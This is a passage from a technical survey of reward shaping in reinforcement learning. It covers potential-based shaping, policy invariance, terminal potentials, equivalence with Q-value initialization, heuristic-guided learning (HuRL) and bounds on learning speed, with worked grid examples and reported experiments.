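The result applies even to the four-cell grid when its moves are fully known. A bonus of 0.9 for returning to S is harmless there because the reward at the goal is 1. If that reward were only 0.5, the bonus would have to stay below 0.91 × 0.5 ≈ 0.46, and a bonus of 0.9 would make the agent keep returning to S. The designer therefore has to know something about the task reward, as well as the moves, to rely on such a bonus.

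### Everything that is safe in one known task

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of one particular task. Let R′ be the new reward. It has the same optimal policies as R if and only if there is a function Ψ that gives each state a number such that

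E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under the original reward. Ψ(s) is the optimal value of s under the new reward. The inequality means that no action does better than this value, and the condition on equality means that the originally optimal actions reach it and no others do.

To test the condition on the bad expert's bonus, let Ψ be 1 in the middle cells, 0.3 in S and 0 in G. With a bonus of 0.5, going back to S gives 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.59, which is below 1, so the condition holds. With a bonus of exactly 0.91, going back gives 0.91 + 0.09 = 1, so the condition fails because an action that was not optimal reaches equality. At this tie, shuttling becomes an additional optimal policy.

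The wider class includes potential-based shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for different outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 in both cases. Changing the rewards to 2 for one outcome and 0 for the other keeps the average at 1, so the optimal policies stay the same. But if the first outcome became 90% likely, the average would rise to 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities change for every state and action, a redistribution that was harmless before could make any policy look optimal. A robot trained in simulation faces such a change when it is used in the real world. Potential-based shaping still preserves the optimal policies in that situation because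 its proof assumes nothing about the transition probabilities.

To apply the general condition, a designer must know the transition probabilities and the optimal actions in each state. The condition is therefore most useful for checking a shaping reward in a small, solved task, or for proving that a restricted family of tasks is safe.

Skalse and colleagues also consider agents that do not always take the best action. A Boltzmann-rational agent may choose any action, with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's advantage, which is its value minus that of the best action. Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both values, so the advantage and the agent's choices stay the same. For such agents, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution, alone or combined, are the only changes to the reward that leave the policy unchanged in a given task.

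### Episodes that end

The infinite telescoping sum leaves only −Φ(s₀) because the agent never stops. If an episode ends after N steps, the shaping rewards add up to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The term γ^N Φ(s_N) depends on where the episode ends, which the agent can influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can change the optimal policy.

His example has a state with potential 0 and two actions, each leading to a different goal. The reward is 0 at g₁ and 100 at g₂, so the agent should go to g₂. The potentials are Φ(g₁) = 1,000 and Φ(g₂) = 10. With shaping, the return is 1,000γ for going to g₁ and 100 + 10γ for going to g₂. At γ = 0.9 these are 900 and 109, so the agent prefers g₁, which has no reward. The same happens for every γ above 10/99 (about 0.1).

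If the episode did not stop, the agent would stay in g₁ and receive a shaping reward of γΦ(g₁) − Φ(g₁) = −100 on every further step at γ = 0.9. These rewards start one step after the move into g₁, so their sum discounted to that move is −100 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −900, which cancels the 900 that the agent gained by entering. When the episode ends at g₁, the agent never receives these negative rewards and keeps the 900. Grześ solves this by setting Φ(s_N) = 0 for the state in which an episode ends. In the example, going to g₁ is then worth 0 and going to g₂ is worth 100, as in the original task.

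A single goal can cause the same problem if the agent can avoid it. In the four-cell grid, let Φ(G) = −4 and all other potentials be 0. Entering the goal then gives a reward of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so the agent does better by walking into a wall until time runs out, which gives 0. If every policy is certain to reach the one goal and there is no discounting, the goal's potential adds the same constant to every return and doesn't change which policies are best.

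Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward of the final move to zero, but this does not solve the problem. The sum then stops one step sooner, at γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)) − Φ(s₀), which still depends on the potential of the last state before the goal. If the states just before two goals have different potentials, the agent may still choose the wrong goal. The 1999 paper's treatment of goals was also insufficient for episodes with several possible endings. Grześ says that Ng, Harada and Russell required zero shaping reward for actions taken in a goal state, but did not consider the goal's own potential, which affects the reward for moving into it.

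The condition also applies when a time limit ends an episode after a fixed number of steps. The agent's last state is then terminal for that episode, so its potential must count as zero there. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes where the agent only passes through it. A potential equal to minus the distance to the goal is zero at the goal, but not where a time limit stops the agent. Bahrpeyma points out that if a program learns its potential during training, the designer has to set the terminal potential to zero explicitly, because the learning process does not guarantee it.

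### The 1999 experiments

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell also tested whether potential-based shaping makes learning faster. Their first experiments used square grids with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent chose one of four directions at each step, moving in that direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gave a reward of −1, and there was no discounting, so the best policy was the one that reached the goal in the fewest steps on average.

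They built the potential as an estimate of V*(s), the return of an optimal policy that starts in s. An agent that tries to move towards the goal gains about 0.8 cells per step in most places, because the random moves roughly cancel. The expected number of steps is then the number of moves to the goal divided by 0.8, which gives

Φ₀(s) = −(horizontal + vertical distance to the goal)/0.8

In a 10 by 10 grid, the start is 18 moves from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. Ng, Harada and Russell also tried 0.5Φ₀, which has the right shape but half the size.

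Without shaping, every move has a reward of −1, so the agent cannot tell from a single step whether it chose well. Shaping with Φ₀ adds 1.25 to the reward for moving one cell closer to the goal and subtracts 1.25 for moving one cell away. Except at the edges of the grid, trying to approach the goal then earns an average total reward of 0 per step, while trying to move away earns an average of −2. With 0.5Φ₀, the averages are −0.5 and −1.5. The gap is half as large, but the reward still favours the right direction from the first step.

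A further experiment used a grid with four numbered flags, which the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. The state recorded how many flags it had collected. Here the potential counted subgoals instead of distance:

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

In this formula, n is the number of subgoals completed out of five, including the goal, and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal. The 0.5 reflects the assumption that the agent is, on average, halfway to its next subgoal. The potential starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag. The agent receives no shaping reward for moves between flags, so this potential requires only a rough estimate of the total time, not the flags' locations. Ng, Harada and Russell compared it with a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁, and with learning without shaping.

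The flags also show how a designer can reward subgoals safely. The agent cannot collect the same flag twice, because the state records its progress. In a task where the agent can lose progress, such as keeping the ball in robot soccer, a potential for having the ball would reward the agent for gaining possession and penalize it for losing the ball. With this potential, the robot that vibrated beside the ball to collect rewards for touching it could not have profited from doing so.

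The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports "substantial reductions in learning time" with distance-based and subgoal-based potentials. All the potentials tested favoured progress towards the goal. The experiments therefore support using good potentials in small grids, but they did not measure how long a misleading potential delays learning.

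## How good and bad potentials affect learning speed

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that adding the shaping reward has the same effect on learning as leaving the reward alone and adding Φ(s) to the starting value of every action in each state s. This result applies to agents that keep a separate value for every state and action in a table. A good potential is therefore a good first guess at the values, whereas the agent has to unlearn a bad one.

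### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Take two Q-learning agents with the same learning rate. The first trains on R + F and starts with the values Q₀(s, a). The second trains on R alone and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose that both go through the same sequence of moves, and write Q for the first agent's current values and U for the second's. Wiewiora's claim is that at every point in training

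U(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

The proof is by induction. The equation holds at the start, because that is how the starting values were chosen. Now assume that it holds before some move from s to s′ with task reward r. The second agent's temporal-difference error is

r + γ max_b U(s′, b) − U(s, a)

= r + γ max_b [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

= r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

The bracketed term in the last line is F, so the two agents have the same error. Both therefore change the value of a in s by the same amount, and the equation still holds after the move.

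If the agents pick actions using only the differences between the action values in a state, they also choose the same actions given the same random draws, because those differences are the same in both tables. Greedy, ε-greedy and Boltzmann action selection all meet this condition. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and to variants such as Sarsa(λ).

In the four-cell grid with the bad potential Φ(S) = 1, the shaped agent starts with every value at 0, while the unshaped agent starts with 1 for the actions in S and 0 elsewhere. Both first move from S to a middle cell. The shaped agent receives −1, so its error is −1. The unshaped agent receives no reward, but its estimate was 1 and the next cell has a value of 0, so its error is also −1. Both then return to S. The shaped agent receives 0.3, while the unshaped agent reaches a state whose untried actions still have a value of 1, worth 0.3 after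 discounting.

The equivalence holds only if the agent chooses actions based on the differences between their values. An agent that picked actions in proportion to their values would choose between values of 1 and 3 with probabilities of 25% and 75%, but adding 10 to both values would change the probabilities to 46% and 54%. The potential must also stay fixed during training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, restates the result and notes that the proof requires the values to be stored in a table. In a neural network, an update for one state changes the values of others, and a designer cannot easily set the starting values one by one.

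Where the equivalence holds, Wiewiora advises designers to set the starting values instead of adding shaping rewards. Shaping may still be useful in continuous tasks, because the potential can be any function of the state, even one that the agent's representation is too coarse to store.

### The ideal potential

The best starting guess is the right answer, so the ideal potential is the optimal state value V*. With Φ = V*, the average shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

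E[R + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

When the potential equals the optimal value function V*, the expected shaped reward is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. The agent can therefore tell good actions from bad ones by their immediate rewards, without waiting to see whether they lead to the goal. If V* were known, there would be little need for learning, so in practice designers use estimates of it as potentials.

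Even V*, the optimal value function, can fail as a potential if the agent's starting values do not suit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested it in a 25 by 25 grid with a reward only at the goal. Agents whose values all started at 1 or at −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Agents that started at 0 quickly found short routes but took much longer to settle.

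If all values start at the same number q, the first update raises an action's value only when R + F is greater than (1 − γ)q. With γ = 0.95, which Müller and Kudenko used in their other grid experiments, this threshold is −0.05 for q = −1. When the agent is 40 moves from the goal, a move away from it has a shaped reward of about −0.013, so even this wrong move gains value when the agent first tries it, and a greedy agent then repeats it. For q = 1 the threshold is 0.05, which no action reaches, so the agent has to try every action many times while all the values fall towards 0.

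Müller and Kudenko's reasoning implies that the starting value should be just below 0, so that an optimal action gains value the first time it is tried and other actions lose value. They report the best results with a value printed as 0.01, which they call pessimistic. A minus sign is probably missing, since −0.01 would fit that description.

### Unlearning a bad potential

A potential gives every action in a state the same starting value. But if the right action leads to a state whose potential is too low, the action's value drops when the agent first tries it. The agent then avoids it, and how long this mistake lasts depends on how often the agent tries the action anyway.

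If an action value is 10 too low and every update uses the correct target, each update with a learning rate of 0.1 removes a tenth of the remaining error. After n updates the error is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls to 0.1 after about 44 updates. If the agent has four actions, explores with ε = 0.1 and takes this action only when exploring, it chooses the action on 0.1/4 = 2.5% of its visits to the state. The 44 updates then take about 44/0.025 = 1,760 visits. The agent may switch to the action sooner if it is much better than the alternatives.

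The number of updates needed to correct an error grows much more slowly than the error itself. An error of 1,000 takes 88 updates to fall to 0.1, twice as many as an error of 10.

These figures are idealised, because the target for one value includes the value of the next state, which may also be wrong. With no discounting, if the next value also starts 10 too low and receives one correct update each time the agent passes through, the first value needs 64 updates, or about 2,560 visits.

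The agent usually corrects an overrated action's value much faster because it keeps choosing that action. If it does so on 92.5% of visits, 44 updates with correct targets take about 48 visits. Correction can be much slower when overrated states lead mostly to one another. Suppose γ is 0.99, the true values are close to 0, and every estimate in the group is 10. Each update's target is then 0.99 times another inflated estimate, so the update removes only 0.1% of the error. If the estimates fall together, each needs about 4,600 updates to reach 0.1.

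Several underrated states in a row slow learning even more. If the agent prefers to turn back at each of four steps on the way to the goal, it must explore in the right direction four times in succession, which has a probability of 0.025⁴, or one in 2.56 million. Wiewiora warns that starting values below the optimal ones can make the time to first reach a goal grow exponentially with the size of the task. In deterministic tasks, high starting values keep this time polynomial, because every action the agent tries loses value and the untried ones become more attractive. A potential that is too high is therefore the better choice when the designer is unsure, although learning can still be slow, as it was for Müller and Kudenko's agents whose values started at 1.

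Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, tested wrong potentials in a maze of rooms. When the agent reached the exit, it earned 100 for each flag it had collected. The potential rose with each completed step of a written plan, and the faulty plans sent the agent to one, two or three flags that did not exist. The agents learned with Sarsa, using a learning rate of 0.1 and ε = 0.1. Agents with a faulty plan hardly changed their behaviour after the first 5,000 episodes and did worse than agents with a correct plan throughout all 50,000.

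The potential in this experiment kept its last value whenever the agent left the plan. It therefore depended on the agent's history as well as its current state, so Wiewiora's equivalence does not strictly apply. Efthymiadis and colleagues also built an agent that searched for any flag it repeatedly failed to find, and deleted the flag from the plan if the search failed. This agent caught up within a few hundred episodes, but it needed a simulator that could return it to earlier positions.

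### Shifting the potential by a constant

Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state does not change which states the potential favours, but it can change how fast the agent learns. Müller and Kudenko use the shifted potential

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1)

which adds b to the reward for every move except the last. If each ordinary move has a task reward of r and all values start at q, they choose b = (1 − γ)q − r. An action's first update then raises its value exactly when the original shaping reward F is positive.

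The experiments tested the shift on grids and on two standard control tasks, Cart Pole and Mountain Car. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole, and the potential was highest when the pole was vertical. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the potential was the car's speed. The agents learned the control tasks with DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the action values.

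| Task | Task reward per move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, reward at goal | 0, and 1 at the goal | Only the matching b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps |
| Grid, cost per move | −1 | With the matching b, runs converged either very quickly or not at all |
| Cart Pole | 1 | Agents with b at or below 0 beat the unshaped agent; with b above 0 they scored close to 0 |
| Mountain Car | −1 | Agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 was best |

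The results in the second grid are mixed because the last move of an episode brings an extra reward of about 20 wherever it happens. With r = −1, q = 0 and γ = 0.95, the formula gives b = 1 and lowers every non-terminal potential by 20, while terminal potentials must stay at 0. Agents also get the extra reward when an episode ends because time runs out, and some kept returning to the cell where an earlier episode had stopped. The extra reward cancels out in the long run, but these runs ended before that happened.

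Khabibullaev and Dandekar trace the early deaths in their lava grid to the same rule. Their potentials were negative everywhere except at terminal states, which include lava. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal.

Müller and Kudenko also describe a problem with potentials that change smoothly. If Φ is positive, a move that raises it by δ still has a negative shaping reward when

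δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at a goal 48 moves away, and γ = 0.95. Each correct move raises the potential by about 0.021. Once the potential passes 0.4, discounting outweighs this gain, so correct moves have negative shaping rewards for the rest of the route. The agent can still learn that other moves are worse, but it has to try them first.

The proposed remedy is a potential that grows exponentially, such as 32^Φ(s). The sign of the shaping reward then depends only on δ, the change in Φ. At γ = 0.95, the shaping reward is positive whenever Φ rises by more than about 0.015, as it does on every correct move in this example.

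### When shaping terms cancel or dominate

Many deep learners add up rewards over several steps before they update. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, point out that shaping terms can then cancel before the agent learns anything from them. They make this point about PPO, a popular algorithm that adjusts a policy directly and uses a second network, the critic, to estimate values. Over n steps from s₀, the shaping rewards add up to

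γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀)

The potential therefore influences the choice of action in s₀ only through the state the agent reaches n steps later. If the sum runs to the end of the episode, the first term is 0, so the potential has no effect on the choice.

PPO usually combines sums of different lengths, so the cancellation is only partial. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also show that if the critic's estimates equal V − Φ, where V is what an unshaped critic would estimate, the error at each step is the same as without shaping. This is the counterpart of Wiewiora's result for algorithms like PPO. Shaping can still affect learning while the critic is adjusting, and their shortest-path potential helped PPO in the lava grid.

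The critic can also have trouble adjusting. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar replaced the lava with a wall and gave the agent a 5 by 5 view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, while all 10 unshaped runs did. In the failed runs, looping until time ran out earned more undiscounted reward than reaching the goal, because a negative potential adds a little reward on every step. Raising the potential by 1 reversed this, but 2 of 10 runs still failed. One untested explanation is that the potential depended on the agent's position in the whole grid, which the critic could not work out from such a small view.

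A perfect potential does not guarantee improvement with PPO either. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a trading game with a known mathematical solution, so the potential could be the exact optimal value function. Across five matched pairs of runs, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of the five pairs improved.

Other algorithms can magnify shaping terms. GRPO, a method for training language models, scores each sample by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group average. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses a version that compares single steps rather than whole episodes. If all task rewards in a group are 0, and half the shaping rewards are 0.001 and half are −0.001, the scores become 1 and −1, so a shaping term that is negligible in the return can still determine the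 updates.

### Potentials learned from misleading data

Designers often lack a good estimate of V* and try to learn one from recordings of another agent or a person doing the task. The estimate is wrong when the demonstrator reacted to an unobserved confounder, something that also affected the outcomes but is missing from the recordings. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the error.

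*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates this with a walking robot that can be stable or unstable. The right step size depends on a hidden variable that the demonstrators can sense but the learner cannot. The table shows the value of each state and the shaping reward for becoming stable when these values are used as the potential. There is no discounting.

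| Source of the potential | Unstable | Stable | Reward for becoming stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True optimal values | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Data from a competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Data from an incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Upper bound from both sets of data | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The competent demonstrator always recovers from instability, so its data make stability look worthless, while the incompetent demonstrator's data make it look harmful. Li and colleagues avoid both errors by computing an upper bound on the optimal value. The data show an action's results only in situations where the demonstrator chose it, so for all other situations the method assumes the highest possible reward and the best possible next state. If a demonstrator chose an action 80% of the time in the last step of a task and earned 0.5 on average, and the highest possible reward is 1, the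 bound for that action is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. With several datasets, the method uses the lowest bound for each state.

These potentials err on the high side, which is safer according to Wiewiora's argument. Li and colleagues tested them in small grids with wind that only the demonstrators could sense. One demonstrator took a risky route past lava but moved only when the air was still. Potentials computed directly from the data slowed learning by drawing the learner towards this route, where the wind pushed it into the lava. With the upper bound, the learner found the safe route efficiently. In an empty grid, the choice of potential made little difference.

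Juliani and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and simulated robots. They built 18 tests from six tasks by hiding one or more sensor readings from the learner, while the recorded demonstrators had used all of them. They trained the learner with the soft actor-critic algorithm because it does not rely on multi-step returns. Two of the comparison potentials came from CQL, which estimates action values from recordings, and T-REX, which infers a reward function from ranked demonstrations. Both are standard methods that ignore confounding. The table gives each agent's best return relative to the unshaped agent.

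| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CQL potential | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| T-REX potential | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Upper-bound potential | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| No shaping, but with memory | 1.93 | 0.89 |

The CQL potential did worse than no shaping in 12 of the 18 tests. In one test with a hopping robot, the unshaped agent reached a return of 3,321 within a million steps, and the agent with the CQL potential reached 1,038. Both had the same optimal policies, but the bad potential still left the agent with a return about two thirds lower at the end of training.

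The upper-bound potential beat no shaping in 15 tests, though often by a tiny margin, and a few large gains raised the mean. When the hopping robot could not sense any of its joint angles, this potential did not help. The neural version replaces the maximum over actions with an average over the demonstrator's actions, so it no longer guarantees an upper bound. Memory, which lets an agent infer hidden readings from past ones, produced far larger gains in some tests and failed badly in others.

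### How potential-based shaping does on the three goals

Potential-based shaping achieves the first goal, exact policy invariance, and the restriction on F matters in practice. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 20 agents with a bonus for every increase in the straight-line potential and no penalty for decreases, and none learned the task. With the potential-based form of the same signal, 17 of 20 agents learned it.

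Potential-based shaping speeds up learning only if the potential resembles the optimal value function V*, at least in how it ranks nearby states, and suits both the agent's starting values and the way the algorithm adds up rewards. The shaping formula does not guarantee these conditions.

With potential-based shaping, a convergent learner eventually recovers from bad advice, but no upper limit on the delay holds for every potential. A designer who does not know how wrong the potential is therefore cannot bound the delay in advance.

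## Heuristics that shorten the horizon, and proofs of faster learning

If a potential equals V*, the immediate reward already tells the agent which action is best, but an ordinary learner still spends its experience working out consequences many steps ahead. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore shorten the learner's horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Their method, HuRL, uses a guess h at the optimal state values, called a heuristic, and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The agent trains with the discount factor λγ and the reward

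r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that. In between, the lower discount factor removes part of the future value, and the added reward replaces it with an estimate from h. If h = V*, an action that leads to s′ is worth

r + (1 − λ)γV*(s′) + λγV*(s′) = r + γV*(s′)

which is its correct value for every λ.

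The agent always acts in the original task and stores the original rewards. Before each round of training, the program recalculates the stored rewards with the current λ and passes them to a standard learning algorithm. Cheng and colleagues intend λ to rise to 1, so that the agent ends up training on the original task.

### Potential-based shaping with a shorter discount

HuRL's reward differs from the usual PBRS reward only by a potential-based term. Since the discount factor is now λγ, a potential h gives the shaping reward λγh(s′) − h(s). Adding this to HuRL's reward gives

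r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) + λγh(s′) − h(s) = r + γh(s′) − h(s)

The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies at the discount factor λγ. Cheng and colleagues prefer their form because it keeps values on the original scale. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and h lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the values in the reshaped task also lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

These policies need not be optimal in the original task, because a potential multiplied by γ no longer cancels when the agent discounts by λγ. In the four-cell grid, let h(S) = 1 and h = 0 elsewhere, a mistake that left the optimal policy unchanged when the designer used h as a potential. At λ = 0.5, the discount factor is 0.15 and an agent in S receives 0.15 each time it walks into a wall. Doing this forever is worth 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.18, but going to the goal is worth only 0.15. The agent prefers the wall until λ passes about 0.54,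 or 0.93 if h(S) = 10 and 0.9993 if h(S) = 1,000. HuRL can therefore offer policy invariance only in the limit as λ approaches 1.

### Regret and bias

For any policy π, Cheng and colleagues split the shortfall from the optimal return into two parts:

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = regret + bias

The regret comes from solving the reshaped task imperfectly. It is the sum, discounted by γ, of how much worse each of the agent's actions is than the best action in the reshaped task, measured along the agent's path in the original task. The agent must therefore choose well in every state it visits, not just in the starting state, even at λ = 0.

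The bias comes from solving the reshaped task instead of the original. If Ṽ* is the optimal value in the reshaped task, then

bias = V*(s₀) − Ṽ*(s₀) + [γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ)] × E[h(s′) − Ṽ*(s′)]

where E averages over the agent's moves, giving later moves less weight. Adding a constant to h changes neither part. If h is within ε of V* in every state, after the best constant shift, Cheng and colleagues bound the bias by ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². This bound is looser than necessary, since it still equals ε at λ = 1, where the bias is zero. An earlier line of their proof simplifies to a tighter bound:

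bias ≤ 2γ(1 − λ)ε/(1 − γ)

The table shows this tighter bound for γ = 0.99.

| λ | Horizon in steps | Largest possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 198ε |
| 0.5 | 2 | 99ε |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19.8ε |
| 0.95 | 17 | 9.9ε |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1.98ε |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100 here. At λ = 0.95, an error of ε = 1 could reduce the return by up to 9.9. With ε = 20 the bound is 198, more than any possible return, so it guarantees nothing. Raising λ to 1 removes the bias but also restores the full horizon. The theorem doesn't limit how much experience the agent wastes while learning, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a bad heuristic can slow learning. It also doesn't prove that a good heuristic speeds up learning, because that depends on how much more easily the chosen algorithm solves short-horizon tasks.

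### Why low guesses are safer

A finer bound treats guesses that are too low differently from guesses that are too high:

bias ≤ (1 − λ)γ × (U + O)

U is the discounted sum of V* − h along the optimal policy's path, so guesses that are too low matter only on that path. O is the discounted sum of h − Ṽ* along the agent's own path, so guesses that are too high can do harm wherever the agent goes.

Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if looking one step ahead never gives a lower value than the heuristic itself:

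h(s) ≤ max_a E[r + γh(s′)]

The guess h(S) = 1 in the four-cell grid fails this test, because the best one-step look-ahead from S gives only 0.3. The value function of any policy passes, as does h = 0 when rewards are never negative. An improvable heuristic never exceeds Ṽ*, so O is at most zero and only errors on the optimal path can add bias.

Pessimistic methods for learning from recorded data, which underestimate the value of actions with little data, can produce such heuristics. The data then need to cover only the states on the optimal path. This preference for low guesses reverses Wiewiora's advice to guess too high rather than too low. An agent with a table of values gradually unlearns a potential that is too high, but HuRL adds h again on every visit, so a guess that is too high keeps attracting the agent for as long as λ is well below 1.

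An improvable heuristic can still be poor. Cheng and colleagues tested two heuristics on a row of ten cells, where the best policy at γ = 0.9 is always to move right. One was the value function of a shortsighted policy, and the other was that of a policy that moved at random. Both were improvable because they were the value functions of actual policies. The random policy earned less from the starting cell, but its values rose and fell in the same pattern as V*. At λ = 0.5, HuRL found the best policy when guided by the random policy's values but not when guided by the shortsighted policy's values, for which only a λ close to 1 guaranteed success.

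### Experiments with HuRL

The main experiments used five simulated robot tasks, with the soft actor-critic algorithm (SAC) as the base learner and 30 runs per method. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target and received a reward of −1 on every step until it did. The heuristic was based on −100 times the distance to the target. HuRL learned the task quickly, while SAC had trouble learning it, with or without the same heuristic as a shaping potential.

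For the other four tasks, Cheng and colleagues trained a network to predict returns from about 500,000 recorded steps and started the agents with a policy copied from the recordings. HuRL learned faster than SAC with the same starting policy, though the gain was small for a running robot called HalfCheetah. In a swimming task, HuRL may have settled on a worse policy. SAC performed worse with the learned heuristic as an ordinary potential than without shaping. Shortening the horizon with h = 0 did not help either, so the gains depended on the information in the heuristic.

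In three of the five tasks, the best schedule found by tuning kept λ constant at 0.5, 0.95 or 0.99, so the agent never trained on the original task and the guarantee of invariance in the limit did not apply. For a hopping robot, λ = 0.95 shortened the horizon from 1,000 steps to about 20, and performance fell when λ was above 0.98.

Cheng and colleagues also tested HuRL on the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, with PPO as the base learner and the same settings for every game. HuRL helped in half of the games and matched PPO in most of the others. But the recordings for each heuristic came from policies saved during an earlier PPO run of 8 million steps, as long as the runs HuRL was supposed to speed up. The robot recordings also came from policies that SAC had already trained on the same tasks. The comparisons don't count this earlier experience, or the 120 extra tuning runs that HuRL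 had in the robot tasks.

None of the robot experiments used a deliberately misleading heuristic. The closest test used a cruder form of pessimism, which gave unfamiliar states the lowest return in the data. It did slightly better than the ordinary learned heuristic in HalfCheetah and worse for a humanoid and the swimmer, but still beat plain SAC. It did not meet the conditions of the theorem about pessimistic heuristics, so these results do not test that theorem.

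### The reward horizon

HuRL's theorem does not quantify how much a shorter horizon speeds up learning. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a bound on learning time for a simple algorithm. They define a task's reward horizon, H, as the number of steps an agent must look ahead to find the right action. In every state the optimal policy visits, maximizing reward over the next H steps must give the correct first action. The best plan's average return must also exceed that of other plans by enough for the agent to detect the difference despite random variation.

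When the agent reaches a state it has not yet solved, it tries every H-step plan equally often and permanently adopts the first action of the best one. It stops after enough consecutive episodes in which it meets only solved states. The bound on the number of episodes grows exponentially with H, but only slightly faster than linearly with the size of the critical region, roughly the set of states that the optimal policy visits. It does not depend on the total number of states. Rare states can still require many episodes, because the bound is inversely proportional to the chance of reaching the least likely state in the region.

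The ten-step lock with two possible moves per step shows why a shorter horizon helps. If the only reward comes at the end, H is 10, and a systematic search may need 1,024 episodes. If a shaping reward follows each group of five correct moves, the agent needs at most 63 episodes, with up to 31 failures for each half and then one success. If a shaping reward follows every correct move, the agent needs at most 11.

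For tasks with random outcomes, Laud and DeJong appear to count too few plans in their published bound. They count k^(H−1)|A|^H, where |A| is the number of actions and k is the number of possible outcomes of each action. With two actions, two outcomes and H = 3, this gives 32. But a complete plan specifies an action for the start, for each of the two outcomes after one step, and for each of the four after two steps. These seven choices give 2⁷ = 128 plans. The formula is correct when each action has only one outcome.

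The bound also assumes that the shaping reward identifies the right action within H steps. If it favours a wrong action, the agent adopts that action permanently, and the bound does not limit the resulting loss. A potential-based reward keeps the right policy optimal, but a bad potential can lengthen the reward horizon. The designer must then supply a larger H, and the learning effort required grows exponentially with H. If Φ = V*, a horizon of one step is enough.

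Laud and DeJong tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They gave a successful shaping reward either after every action or as an average at the end of each block of 5 or 15 actions. The table shows how many episodes the walker needed before it averaged at least 11 metres, based on ten runs per condition.

| Shaping reward | Episodes |
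|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Shorter delays clearly helped, but learning time grew much more slowly than the exponential bound suggests. Q-learning does not test every plan separately, so that bound does not describe it. All the shaped conditions used the same good advice, so the experiment does not show what a misleading signal would do.

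Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, developed the effective horizon, a related measure that better reflects how deep learners perform. It is roughly the number of steps an agent must search ahead if it estimates everything after that by acting at random. They studied 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value under a random policy. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks within 5 million steps, but only 15 of the other 51. This may help explain why the random policy's values worked so well as a heuristic in the ten-cell row. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the effective horizon also predicts how reward shaping affects learning, unlike the earlier bounds they compared.

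### Ruling out part of the task

Gupta and colleagues use advice to reduce how much of the task the agent must explore. They start with UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities from experience and plans with those estimates. It adds a bonus to the reward for actions it has seldom tried, which makes uncertain actions look better than they probably are. The bonus is proportional to L/√N, where L is the episode length and N is the number of times the agent has tried the action.

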